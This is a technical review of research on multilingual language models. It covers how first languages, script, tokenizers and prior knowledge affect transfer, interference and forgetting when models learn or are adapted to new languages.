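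If training on L1 text stops when L2 text begins, a later decline in the L1 is forgetting. If L1 text continues alongside the L2 text, the model largely keeps its L1, and the experiment instead tests whether the L1 helps or harms learning of the L2.

### Four first languages before English

In *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models*, Oba, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) trained masked language models with 18 million parameters on about 100 million words of French, German, Russian or Japanese. They then added English example sentences written for language learners, keeping the first language in the training data. Control models skipped the first stage. They tested the models' English grammar on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

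| L1 | Script | Basic order, as classified in the study | English accuracy | Gain from training on the L1 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Latin | SVO | 58.0 | +5.3 |
| German | Latin | SOV | 61.1 | +5.2 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | SVO | 52.8 | +0.7 |
| Japanese | Kana and Chinese characters | SOV | 56.2 | +1.5 |

French, German, Russian and Japanese together cover both word orders in both Latin and non-Latin script, which few sets of real languages do. The gains were about five points for French and German, which use the Latin alphabet, and about one for Russian and Japanese, so they follow script rather than word order. But French and German also share far more vocabulary with English than Russian and Japanese do, and German word order is mixed. The scores are also barely above guessing and varied by 1.2 points on average between runs, so the gains for Russian and Japanese may be noise.

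The languages group differently on one type of sentence pair. In *What did the dog chase?*, the question word comes first and leaves a gap after the verb. On pairs that test such gaps, the L1 added 4.5 points for French, 4.8 for German, 4.1 for Russian and only 1.1 for Japanese. According to Oba and colleagues, Japanese is the only one of the four in which the gap comes before the word that fills it. Grammar may therefore help where two languages build a construction alike, even if the average over all constructions mostly reflects script or vocabulary. Accuracy on these pairs was between 51% and 68%, too low for the differences to be strong evidence.

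With more English text, the differences between L1s shrank. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-2 models on one of ten natural languages or Java, and then on English, with 100 million tokens of each. Perplexity per character was between 2.3 and 2.5. Models with an L1 were usually 0.1 to 0.3 worse than a model trained only on English, and the gap generally grew with the L1's distance from English. BLiMP accuracy showed no such pattern, and Java helped more than most of the natural languages did.

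A pattern on BLiMP appeared only when Constantinescu and colleagues made the models less able to change. They used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss during training on the L2:

total loss = loss on the L2 + λ × sum over parameters of F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of parameter i at the end of L1 training, F_i estimates how much that parameter matters for the L1, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With the penalty, models learned English grammar better when their L1 was related to English. The researchers suggest that relatedness affects the start of L2 training and that more English text then wipes out the effect. That would reconcile their results with those of Oba and colleagues, whose models saw little English text, although the two teams also used different kinds of model.

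Starting English late did not in itself hurt the models' English. In larger runs, with 600 million tokens per language, models that finished German or Finnish before starting English usually did at least as well in English as models that learned both from the start.

### Fifteen first languages and four starting points

Issam and colleagues trained GPT-2 models for 64,000 steps and introduced English at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 to see how the effect of the L1 depends on the amount of each language. They kept training on the L1 after introducing English, so their experiments with 15 L1s measure interference and transfer, not forgetting. They also removed sentences that mixed languages, because English words in the L1 text would teach the model English early. This removed about 48 million sentences from the Indonesian data alone.

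They correlated negative transfer, the share of sentence pairs that only the monolingual English model got right, with syntactic distance from English. They plotted negative transfer below zero, so a negative correlation means that more distant L1s do more harm. With English present from the start, the rank correlation was −0.37, which is not statistically significant with 15 languages (p = 0.175). With the latest start, it was −0.74 (p = 0.002). The paper's discussion gives −0.84 for negative transfer and −0.74 for positive transfer, so one of the passages must be wrong, though the direction is the same in both.

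The effect is also smaller than the correlation might suggest. The fitted slope went from −2.68 to −7.07, and these values make sense only as percentage points per unit of distance. Russian is 0.19 from English on this scale and Japanese is 0.50, so the fitted difference in negative transfer between them is about 0.8 points with English from the start and 2.2 points with the latest start.

Models that start English late also see less of it, so either the order or the amount could strengthen the correlation. To separate the two, Issam and colleagues trained models on the same unequal amounts of text but mixed the languages from the first step. As in their main experiment, they put an L1 translation in front of each English test sentence and counted how many answers it changed. The translation changed fewer answers in these models than in those that had learned the L1 first, and harmful changes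 fell most. The order of the languages therefore matters apart from their amounts.

These translations also had a larger effect in models that started training on English late. With English from the start, adding the translation raised positive transfer by an average of 6.9 points and negative transfer by 7.6. With the latest start, the increases were 7.6 and 10.6 points. These averages are calculated from the paper's sums over the 15 L1s. The help from an L1 seems to level off when the model knows little English, while the harm keeps growing.

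Syntax does not account for all of this. When the researchers replaced the translation with an unrelated sentence, gains fell and harm rose, and it made little difference whether that sentence illustrated the same grammatical phenomenon as the test pair. When they scrambled the words of the translation, gains stayed about the same, but harm increased twice as much as with an unrelated sentence. Much of the gain therefore comes from the translation's words and meaning, while its word order seems mainly to prevent confusion.

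Issam and colleagues romanized the seven L1s that do not use the Latin alphabet (Arabic, Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Thai) and trained new models. The translations, now also in Latin letters, corrected significantly more answers than before. They also made more correct answers wrong, but with only seven languages that increase was not significant. A different script therefore seems to limit how strongly an L1 affects English, mostly by limiting how much it helps. The team did not report whether syntactic distance still predicted interference after romanization, so it is unknown how much of the −0.74 is due to script. They also trained each model with only one random seed.

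### Where the first language shows up inside the model

Issam and colleagues then tested whether models with similar L1s process English grammar in the same parts of the network. For each type of BLiMP pair, they selected the 5% of units that responded most strongly to the acceptable sentences compared with the unacceptable ones, 3,223 units in all. Switching these off lowered accuracy by up to 3 points, while switching off random units lowered it by less than 1. For each of the 105 pairs of L1s, they counted the selected units that the two models shared and corrected for the overlap found in untrained networks.

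When English was present from the start, the overlap had no significant relation to the distance between the two L1s (partial correlation 0.12). When English was introduced later, the correlation was between −0.23 and −0.26, and it reached −0.37 with a translation before the sentence, so models with similar L1s used somewhat more of the same units for English. However, a correlation of −0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ranks, and the 105 pairs are not independent observations because they come from only 15 models.

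The effect of the L1 also differed between layers. A GPT-2 model of this size has 12 layers, and applying its final output step after any layer gives a provisional prediction. Without a translation, if English had started late, the early layers of models with different L1s differed more the further apart those L1s were. Towards the last layers, the models' judgements of English became much more alike, with an average similarity of up to 0.85. With a translation, the L1 affected predictions only after the sixth layer, from which point German, French and Spanish translations were increasingly helpful, while Japanese, Korean and Thai ones were increasingly harmful.

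Testing only the final output can therefore miss traces of the L1, which may be one reason studies disagree about whether the L1 matters.

### When the first language stops

A model's performance in its L1 collapses when training on L1 text stops. When Constantinescu and colleagues trained models on English and then only on German or Finnish, the models lost almost all the English they had learned. Continuing to include English text prevented this. Longer L1 training did not make the L1 more durable, since performance in German and Finnish as L1s also collapsed in models that had made 48 passes through the L1 text instead of six. Penalizing parameter changes protected the L1, but keeping L1 performance at its original level raised the loss on the L2 by roughly 1.5.

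In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the damage depends on which language comes next. They trained 16 GPT-2 models, each with 124 million parameters, pairing English with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek in both orders. Each model first trained on its first language (L1) for 64,000 steps. For the next 64,000 steps, half of the models trained on only the second language (L2) and half on an even mix of both. The paper calls the mixed models "simultaneous", although they too started with only the L1.

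In the models that dropped English, the loss on English text rose sharply and stayed high. It rose least after Dutch, more after Spanish and Polish, and most after Greek. On BLiMP, all four models ended with lower accuracy than they had after only 10,000 steps of English.

This order fits script better than it fits grammar. Polish and Greek both mark subjects and objects with case endings and have freer word order than English, whereas Spanish does neither to the same degree. If these differences governed the damage, Polish should have done about as much as Greek, but it did about as much as Spanish. Greek is the only one of the four that does not use the Latin alphabet, so it shares almost no tokens with English. However, Greek also differs in expressing the passive with a special form of the verb (*klotsaei*, "kicks", and *klotsiete*, "is kicked"), where the other languages use a separate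 word for "is". One model for each pair and order, and four L2s, are too few to settle whether script explains the damage.

Training on Dutch may have caused the least forgetting of English partly because Dutch web text contains English. Arnett and colleagues suspected this because the loss on English fell quickly in models that were supposedly training only on Dutch. The English in the Dutch text would act like a small amount of continued English training, which is known to reduce forgetting.

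### Priming that outlasts the loss

Although the models had lost most of their L1, some still showed structural priming, in which a sentence in one language makes the same construction more probable in the other. The tests used sentences about giving and possession for Dutch, and active and passive sentences for Spanish, Polish and Greek. In models that kept both languages, priming could appear within 600 steps of introducing the L2, after about 4.9 million L2 tokens.

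All the Dutch and Spanish models still showed priming at the end of training, after training on their first language had stopped, though the effect was weaker than in the mixed models. Among the others, Arnett and colleagues report a significant effect only for the model that learned English and then Polish. The evidence was clearest for Dutch. In the model that learned English and then Dutch, accuracy on English grammar fell while priming between the two languages appeared and stayed fairly strong.

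Polish is therefore similar to Spanish in how much the loss rises, but closer to Greek in priming. Script could explain the similarity to Spanish. Grammar could explain the priming result, since priming tests a particular construction and Polish and Greek rely less on word order to express it. The Dutch results are hard to compare with the rest because they involve different constructions.

Priming was also stronger when the target sentence was English, whichever language the model had learned first. Arnett and colleagues think this may be because word order carries more information in English, but English text in the other corpora could also be the cause. Using a different test, Issam and colleagues found a similar imbalance with ten other target languages.

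### Output disappears first

The surviving priming suggests that a model can stop producing good English without losing everything it had learned about English. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, tested this directly. They trained a next-word model with 34 million parameters on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then continued with English alone for 100,000 steps. At many points along the way they took four measurements:

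| What they measured | What happened to French |
|---|---|
| How often the model wrote French when it generated text freely | Fell close to zero well before step 100 |
| Whether its representation of a French sentence differed from that of the same words shuffled | Deteriorated only after about step 100 |
| How well it predicted an English sentence that followed French text | Deteriorated more slowly than its prediction of French |
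| How quickly it recovered French when bilingual training resumed | Almost at once from step 100, slowly from step 1,000 |

Up to about step 100, the model no longer wrote French but could still use French text as context. From step 1,000 onwards, relearning French took nearly as long as learning it did for a model trained only on English. The results were similar when training continued in French instead of English, and also for English and Turkish, which differ much more in word order and morphology than English and French do.

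The team explained the two speeds with experiments on an artificial grammar. During fine-tuning, text that never contains certain patterns gives the model a consistent reason to make them improbable, so the parameters keep moving in the same direction. After t steps with learning rate η (the size of each step), they have moved a distance proportional to η × t. The representations, by contrast, seem to degrade through random variation between batches of text. Random steps partly cancel, so that the distance grows only as η × √t. The time needed to cover a given distance is then:

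steady change: t ∝ 1/η

random drift: t ∝ 1/η²

Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make output disappear three times more slowly and representations degrade nine times more slowly. Measurements at three learning rates fitted these predictions. A penalty that pulled parameters back towards their original values kept the representations intact, but output still changed as quickly as before. Constantinescu and colleagues used a similar penalty but weighted it by each parameter's importance.

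Both language pairs use the Latin alphabet, so the experiment cannot show how script affects forgetting between languages. The researchers made only one fine-tuning run per language kept, and they did not compare how quickly French and Turkish degrade. Their documents also switched languages at random from sentence to sentence, which teaches a model to choose between languages. When French stops appearing, always choosing English is the correct prediction, whether or not the model has forgotten French.

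*Lost but not erased* (2026) reports traces of a forgotten language in speech models as well. In a much smaller study, *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) trained a two-layer GPT-2 on English and then on German or Finnish. They compared the model's representations of 20 English sentences before and after the switch, layer by layer, using cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated).

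| Part of the model | After one pass of German | After two | After one pass of Finnish | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| Layer 1 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The embeddings changed almost completely within one pass, while the deeper layers changed little. Finnish, the more distant language, caused no more change than German, and slightly less in layer 1. The study can't show that the model kept its English grammar and lost only its words, because the model received only 70 updates on English, from 2,490 sentences, and so had learned little English. The deeper layers may also have stayed similar because the model gives nearly all sentences the same representation, a possibility that Benymon and colleagues raise but did not test. They trained one model per condition and did not measure how well any of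 the models predicted English.

### What "forgetting" refers to

A rise in loss on the L1 can come from suppression, in which the model no longer expects the language, or from erasure, in which it has lost the representations it needs to process it. The distinction matters for comparing languages because suppression alone can make one L2 look more destructive than another. Suppose that a model has kept all its English but treats each next word as English with a probability of only ε:

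p(word) = ε × p_English(word) + (1 − ε) × p_L2(word)

If the English part of the model gives an English word a probability of 0.1, the loss from that part alone is 2.3. With ε = 0.001 and Greek as the L2, the loss rises to 9.2, because p_L2 is practically zero for a word in Latin letters. With Dutch as the L2, the model has kept just as much English, but the loss rises only to 5.3 if the same token is also a plausible Dutch word with a probability of 0.005.

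Shared tokens could therefore produce the order that Arnett and colleagues found, with the smallest rise after Dutch and the largest after Greek, even if the models had lost equal amounts of English. Suppression is unlikely to be the full explanation, because those models trained on the L2 for 64,000 steps. Luo and colleagues found that a language was already hard to recover after 1,000 steps, though their models and training settings were different. Priming survived after Dutch and Spanish, perhaps because those languages kept using representations that English also needs.

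Relearning speed is a better test of erasure than loss is, but stronger suppression also slows relearning. In the artificial grammar, relearning slowed while the representations were still intact, because the model needed more steps to reverse the suppression. The four English models, each later trained on Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek, were not given a relearning test, so it is unknown whether training on Greek erased more English than the other languages did or only suppressed it more strongly.

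## Adapting large pretrained models to new languages

To add a language, developers usually continue training a pretrained model, which may already have some ability in that language. Researchers who build small models know how much text in each language the models were trained on, but the makers of large models often do not publish these figures. Most research on large models also tests only their output, without the relearning test that Luo and colleagues used to distinguish suppressed abilities from lost ones.

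### Fifty-two languages in turn

Khelli and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on 11,500 labelled requests in each of 52 languages, one language after another. In some runs they froze XLM-R's own parameters and trained only an adapter, a small set of added ones. They used a common type of adapter called LoRA, which changes each large table of parameters W₀ to

W = W₀ + B × A

where B and A are narrow tables with few entries. The smallest adapter had 5.4 million parameters, against 278 million in the full model.

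| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| All languages mixed | 75.0 |
| A separate model for each language | 73.0 |
| One model, languages in turn | 66.2 |
| One shared adapter, languages in turn | 60.2–61.3 |
| A separate adapter for each language | 72.1–73.2 |

The model scored about nine points lower when trained on the languages one after another than when trained on them mixed together. The shared adapter did even worse, probably because it held nearly everything the model had learned about the task, and each new language could overwrite it.

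Khelli and colleagues conclude that languages in non-Latin scripts are more prone to forgetting and help other languages less. They base this on heatmaps and give no averages by script. The most damaging languages were simplified and traditional Chinese and Japanese. Greek, which has its own alphabet, was among the most stable, along with Norwegian, Catalan and Portuguese. The results therefore fit an explanation particular to Chinese and Japanese at least as well as a divide between Latin and other scripts. These two languages also combined poorly with others in joint training. Neither puts spaces between words, which may matter in a task that labels words.

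Another problem with the claim about proneness to forgetting is that it rests on changes in the average score over all languages learned so far. These changes show how much damage had occurred by the time the model learned Chinese, but not how well it retains Chinese during later training.

A language's position in the sequence matters too. German seemed to improve the average more than any other language, but Khelli and colleagues suspect this was because of its place in the sequence. Their orders support this, since German comes directly after Japanese in one and directly after Chinese in another, when scores have just fallen and have room to recover. The team also arranged the fifth order deliberately, putting the languages they had found most destructive near the end, with Chinese and Japanese in places 47 to 49.

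The damage also depended on the pair of languages. In the first order, training on Chinese lowered the scores of many languages but raised the score of Japanese, which uses Chinese characters.

The study did not vary script on purpose, so its evidence on script is only observational. Scarce pretraining text cannot explain the results for Chinese and Japanese, because XLM-R was pretrained on plenty of text in both. But the task itself seems harder in some languages. When each language had its own model, which rules out forgetting, the group of widely used languages that includes Chinese, Japanese and Hindi scored 69.4, compared with 74.1 for the middle group.

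Two years earlier, Winata, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Massively Multilingual Continual Learning*, had trained the same model on up to 51 languages, one after another. Backward transfer was −16.9 points for name finding in 40 languages, −7.9 for marking items in requests and −3.2 for intent classification. In one set of name-finding runs, they grouped the languages by family, expecting that training on related languages in a row would reduce forgetting, but the scores were about the same as with random orders.

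Lowering the learning rate at each new language had a much larger effect, improving backward transfer in name finding from −16.9 to −4.2. Comparisons of forgetting between languages therefore have to keep the learning rate the same.

### Galician, Swahili and Urdu

Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, chose their languages to separate relatedness from script. They worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which officially supports English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. Galician is close to Spanish and Portuguese and uses the Latin alphabet. Swahili also uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to any of the supported languages. Urdu is close to Hindi but uses a script that none of the supported languages use. The study includes no unrelated language in an unsupported script, and only one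 language for each of the other combinations.

Continued pretraining used about 1.2 billion tokens of one new language and no text in the old ones. The table shows accuracy on natural language inference after training all the model's parameters. Guessing gives 33.3%.

| Test language | Before | After Galician | After Swahili | After Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.9 | 50.9 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
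| German | 52.1 | 43.2 | 41.3 | 37.1 |
| Spanish | 51.3 | 47.3 | 44.4 | 34.9 |
| French | 50.1 | 40.8 | 44.5 | 35.9 |
| Hindi | 49.0 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.8 |
| Thai | 47.4 | 33.8 | 35.0 | 36.4 |
| Galician | 47.6 | 50.9 | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| Swahili | 39.2 | 32.6 | 45.5 | 34.3 |
| Urdu | 36.4 | 37.4 | 33.5 | 39.7 |

Owodunni and Kumar report that Thai and Hindi suffered disproportionately, and see this as a sign of negative transfer between languages that do not share a script. The table shows this pattern after training on Galician and Swahili, but Spanish, German and French all lost more than Hindi after training on Urdu. Most of these scores were also so close to chance that they could hardly have fallen further. On a common-sense test with two possible answers, Thai started at 57.6%, so it could lose little. Training on Swahili lowered Thai by 2 points and Spanish by 24, from 81.4% to 57.4%.

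The pattern also disappeared with LayRA, their own method, which mainly trains adapters in the first ten and last two layers. On the inference test, French then lost the most among the supported languages after adaptation to Galician (3.9 points), and Spanish lost the most after Swahili (3.9) and Urdu (7.5). Adapters reduced forgetting here, whereas the shared adapter of Khelli and colleagues increased it. The results probably differ because the old languages were stored in Llama's frozen parameters and not in the adapter.

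Owodunni and Kumar found the best balance of learning and retention with Galician and attribute it to transfer from Spanish and Portuguese. Spanish scores fell less after training on Galician than on Swahili, but scores in French, also a Romance language, fell more. Llama scored 47.6% in Galician before the training, not far below Spanish, although Galician is not on its official language list. Galician therefore needed smaller changes to the model than Swahili or Urdu, so the good retention may come from Llama's existing ability in Galician as much as from its relatedness to Spanish and Portuguese. Of the new languages, Swahili improved most, by 6.2 points, compared with 3.4 for Galician and 3.3 for Urdu.

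Adding a new language could still reduce accuracy in an earlier one that shared its alphabet. Using LayRA to add Swahili after Galician lowered Galician accuracy on a paraphrase test from 65.3% to 55.7%. In the reverse order, Swahili accuracy fell from 61.2% to 47.5%. On an inference test, accuracy fell by only about two points in each case.

### Tokenizers that do not cover the script

Urdu did worst overall in Llama 3.1, in both learning and retention, despite its similarity to Hindi. Owodunni and Kumar attribute this to the tokenizer, which cuts Urdu words into many small pieces. Results from Qwen 2.5, which supports Arabic, back this explanation. Full training raised its inference test score from 34.7% to 45.1% in Urdu and from 34.8% to 46.5% in Swahili, a similar gain. But the two models were pretrained on different data, and the Arabic text Qwen was trained on may also have helped it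 with Urdu.

The comparison used 1.2 billion tokens for each language, but the tokenizer splits Urdu into more pieces than Galician. The Urdu sample therefore contained less text, which could explain part of Urdu's disadvantage.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) compared how many tokens Qwen3 needs for the same sentences in 111 languages, and reports that languages with little text in the tokenizer's training data need several times as many as others. Developers still tend to keep the pretrained model's tokenizer. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that they rarely test whether it suits the new language, and that adding tokens often brings short-term gains that do not generalize.

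A tokenizer built with byte-pair encoding can gain tokens by resuming its merging process on new text. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) does this with multilingual text, so that most old tokens carry over unchanged and new ones form for the poorly covered scripts. The Nvidia model whose Kannada score rose by 14 points after further training had also received an expanded tokenizer, so its gain may come from the new tokens, the new text or both.

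Extending the merges does not always work. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) traces a failure in Nepali to an earlier step, where a fixed rule cuts text into chunks and merges cannot join tokens from different chunks. The rule in OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, does not count Devanagari vowel signs as letters, so it cuts नेपाली ("Nepali") into six chunks.

According to Owodunni and Kumar, earlier work found that expansion also worsens forgetting of the old languages. Because expansion changes the number of parameters, the adapted model cannot be averaged with the original, a way to reduce forgetting that takes little compute.

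### How much the base model already knows

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found that the English text developers often mix in to prevent forgetting also improves results in the new language. They continued pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 4.6 billion tokens of Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, with or without English text making up a fifth of the total. Models trained with and without English predicted Basque about equally well, but on Basque exam questions they scored 34.1% and 28.9% respectively, compared with 27.4% for the original Llama 2.

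The model trained without English lost much of its ability to infer a rule from examples, a skill that doesn't depend on any particular language. The team wrote a test in which the model sees a few examples such as *85, 24, 63: 85* and has to work out the rule, here to pick the largest number. Without English, accuracy fell almost to zero in the first few steps of training and then only partly recovered. By step 100, the parameters had moved seven times as far from their starting values as in the run with English. Including English only in the first 1,000 of the 10,000 steps worked about as well as including it throughout, so most of the damage must occur early.

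Elhady and colleagues trained different base models on the same new language, Basque, but did not deliberately vary a linguistic factor. The table gives each model's perplexity on Basque before the training and its accuracy on the pattern test.

| Base model | Perplexity on Basque | Pattern test before | After Basque only | After Basque and English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 23.6 | 44.7 | 20.1 | 43.4 |
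| Llama 2, 13 billion | 13.7 | 49.2 | 29.4 | 47.8 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.3 | 51.9 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.2 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 42.0 |

The loss without English shrinks from 24.6 points in the smaller Llama 2 to 0.1 in Llama 3.1. The models that already predicted Basque well lost the least, presumably because Basque text required smaller changes to their parameters. The perplexities are only roughly comparable because the models use different tokenizers, and the models differ in other ways too. But differences in grammar or script cannot explain this variation, because the new language is Basque in every row. In a study that adds different languages to one model, researchers could easily mistake differences in the model's prior knowledge of those languages for an effect of linguistic distance.

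Without English, the smaller Llama 2 scored 20.1% on the pattern test after Basque, 23.8% after Arabic and 27.3% after Indonesian. Script does not explain this order, since Arabic falls between two languages written in Latin letters. Familiarity might, because Llama 2's pretraining text was 0.03% Indonesian and less than 0.005% Basque or Arabic. With English included, the order reversed, to 43.4% after Basque, 32.6% after Arabic and 30.8% after Indonesian, which neither script nor familiarity predicts.

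### Five groups of languages in Gemma

Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, asked whether a model forgets less when it trains on one group of languages at a time. They continued pretraining the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 32 languages in five groups, with 5 billion tokens per group. One model trained on all five groups together, and five others trained on one group each. The table gives accuracy on a four-choice reading-comprehension test in the training languages.

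| Group | Before | All groups together | Own group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 74.8 | 62.5 | 74.6 |
| Germanic | 75.8 | 64.2 | 75.6 |
| Slavic | 71.9 | 61.9 | 72.6 |
| Austronesian | 66.8 | 58.7 | 66.1 |
| Indic | 60.1 | 53.5 | 59.3 |

The study deliberately varied how languages were grouped, but the joint model also trained with a learning rate 2.5 times as high and was allowed about three times as many steps. These settings could account for much of the gap, since Winata and colleagues cut forgetting by three quarters by lowering the learning rate. The losses therefore cannot be attributed to mixing unrelated languages.

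Joint training lowered scores by 12.3 points for the Romance languages and 6.6 for the Indic ones, but the Romance languages had started further above guessing. As a share of each group's margin over guessing, the losses are closer, at 25% and 19%. Also, not every group is a language family. The Indic group includes Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, which are Dravidian languages unrelated to Hindi.

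These losses occurred in languages that the model was training on. It got better at predicting text in them, with average perplexity falling from 10.2 to 7.2, but comprehension scores fell in 27 of the 28 languages tested and rose only in Hindi, by 2.5 points. As with Llama 2, the model had lost a skill rather than its knowledge of a language. Translation scores rose in every group after the same joint training.

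Languages left out of the training text show forgetting more directly. Ahuja and Blevins tested 22 of them on the models trained on only one group. Perplexity on the Slavic group's left-out languages rose slightly, from 7.4 to 7.6. But training on six Austronesian languages raised perplexity on five others, including Waray and Māori, from 14.0 to 28.4, even though all of them share a family and the Latin alphabet. One possible explanation is that a model that has just trained on Cebuano predicts Cebuano words in Waray text. Gemma's developers have not published which languages it was trained on, so it is also unclear how much Waray or Māori was in its original training data.

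The causes of forgetting are also hard to separate in translation systems. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) fine-tuned a small model to translate African languages and measured the effect on other languages with MetricX-24, an automatic score. Results worsened by 95.1% for Asian languages and by 81.0% for European ones. When the training data also included Asian and European translations, the losses shrank to 16.8% and 6.7%. Script might explain why the Asian languages lost more, but so might how well the model knew them beforehand, and the experiment did not vary either factor.

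When facts are deliberately removed from a model in one language, the effect also spreads more to languages that share its script or family. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), it spread more between languages with the same alphabet, such as Turkish and English, than between languages that share neither script nor family, and it spread furthest from languages that were common in the pretraining text.

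### Which languages help others in fine-tuning

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, looked for asymmetric effects by fine-tuning seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, each time on one test in one language. Scores on the same test in other languages rose by 1.6 points on average. Scores on other tests fell by 1.6 points in the language used for fine-tuning and by 1.2 points in other languages.

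The paper gives each language a donor score, its average effect on other languages in the same test, and a recipient score, their average effect on it. Turkish scored highest on both, with 7.1 as a donor and 9.6 as a recipient. According to the paper, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Yoruba were weak in both roles. However, the languages were not all in the same tests, and fine-tuning helped much more on some tests than on others.

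| Kind of test | Average change in other languages | Weak languages included |
|---|---|---|
| Social stereotypes | +10.5 | none |
| Truthfulness | +4.2 | none |
| Common sense | +1.0 | Japanese |
| General knowledge | +0.8 | Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Yoruba |
| Coding | −0.1 | Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai |
| Mathematics | −3.2 | Japanese, Swahili, Thai |

Turkish appears only in the test of social stereotypes, which covers four languages and shows by far the largest gains. None of the five weak languages appears in that test or in the one on truthfulness. The ranking therefore depends at least partly on the choice of tests, and it cannot show that Turkish grammar or spelling makes Turkish a good source. The choice of tests does not explain Yoruba's donor score of −5.4, because Yoruba appeared only in the general-knowledge test, where the average change was slightly positive. The models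 may have known too little Yoruba to learn much from the questions, but the study did not test this.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to account for prior knowledge by comparing each change with the model's score before fine-tuning. The starting score explained only 2.3% of the variance in these changes for the same test in other languages. This is weak evidence against an effect of prior knowledge, because the starting score also depends on the test's difficulty and how well the model follows its format.

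They also attributed 29% of the variation in those same-test changes to the source, 31% to the target and 9% to the choice of model. The remaining 31% covers noise and everything specific to a source-target pair, including any effect of linguistic distance. Each source is a test in a particular language, so the 29% combines the effects of the language and the test, which can't be separated from these figures.

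## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers examine the vectors inside a model to find out whether it handles the grammar of two languages with the same parts of its network, which test scores cannot show. Transfer between Spanish and Italian, for example, might come from shared words or from a single mechanism for plural subjects that serves both languages. Starting from each token's embedding, every layer computes a new vector for that token. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 has 28 layers, and each vector contains 3,072 numbers. Researchers call each position in the vector a unit.

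Researchers can compare the vectors of different languages, or look for units that respond to a particular construction. They can also change a vector while the model runs and check whether its output changes. Only this last method tests whether the model uses what they found.

### Distances between languages

In a 2022 study of mBERT, Xu and colleagues represented a grammatical relation by subtracting one word's vector from another's. For the object in *the dog chased the cat*, they subtracted the vector of *cat* from that of *chased*. They then measured how far apart these difference vectors were for each pair of languages. They reported that the distances agreed closely with linguists' descriptions of the languages, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in the seventh layer.

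Most of this agreement did not depend on what mBERT's layers had learned. The correlation was 0.72 for the embeddings alone, and 0.68 when the layers above the embeddings had random parameters. The embeddings also reflect vocabulary and script, so the correlation of 0.80 is weak evidence that mBERT had learned how the grammars differ. Training mattered more for predicting transfer. Distances from the seventh layer predicted the loss in parsing accuracy between languages better than distances from the embeddings (0.51) or the random layers (0.45).

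Xu and colleagues could predict the distances between languages from 116 grammatical features in WALS, with an R² of 0.85, and word-order features contributed most to the prediction. After they fine-tuned mBERT on Polish, its distances between English and the other languages no longer correlated significantly with the original ones.

*Identifying the Correlation Between Language Distance and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023) reports that transfer also correlates with how much fine-tuning changes a model's representation of the target language. Syntactic, family and geographic distance predicted both transfer and this change better than distances based on sounds did.

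Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, compared 38 Indo-European languages in 12 models, using 7,500 sentences per language. They built a family tree from the distances between languages inside each model and compared it with a published tree based on shared vocabulary. Across eight models, those whose trees matched the published one more closely tended to be more accurate at natural language inference (rank correlation 0.81). But training on many languages could raise both the match and the accuracy, and eight models are too few to separate the effect of such training from any effect of the match itself.

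Script only partly determined the trees. Slavic languages split into a Cyrillic group and a Latin one, but Hindi and Urdu stayed together despite their different scripts. Rakshit and colleagues conclude that relatedness matters more than script. In two models whose training they could follow, the match with the published tree began to appear within the first 100 steps. A model has probably learned little grammar by then, so the early match may come from words and spellings.

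### Units for a language and units for a rule

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give script a larger role in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They searched Llama and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters for units that are active mainly in one language. They repeated the search on romanized text and on text with shuffled words, and measured overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either.

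In the smallest Llama model, the overlap between the units for a language's native script and those for its romanized form was usually below 0.3. Romanized text also shared almost no units with English. Shuffling the words changed the units much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, the overlap between original and shuffled text was often above 0.7. The larger models showed the same pattern, although they could translate romanized text fairly well.

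The search method is biased towards this result because it selects units that distinguish one language from the others, and characters do that better than word order does. It would not select a unit for a grammatical rule that many languages share. Verma and colleagues also found that the units active in both scripts gave the best predictions of a language's grammar, sounds and ancestry, so the models seem to contain both script-specific units and more general ones.

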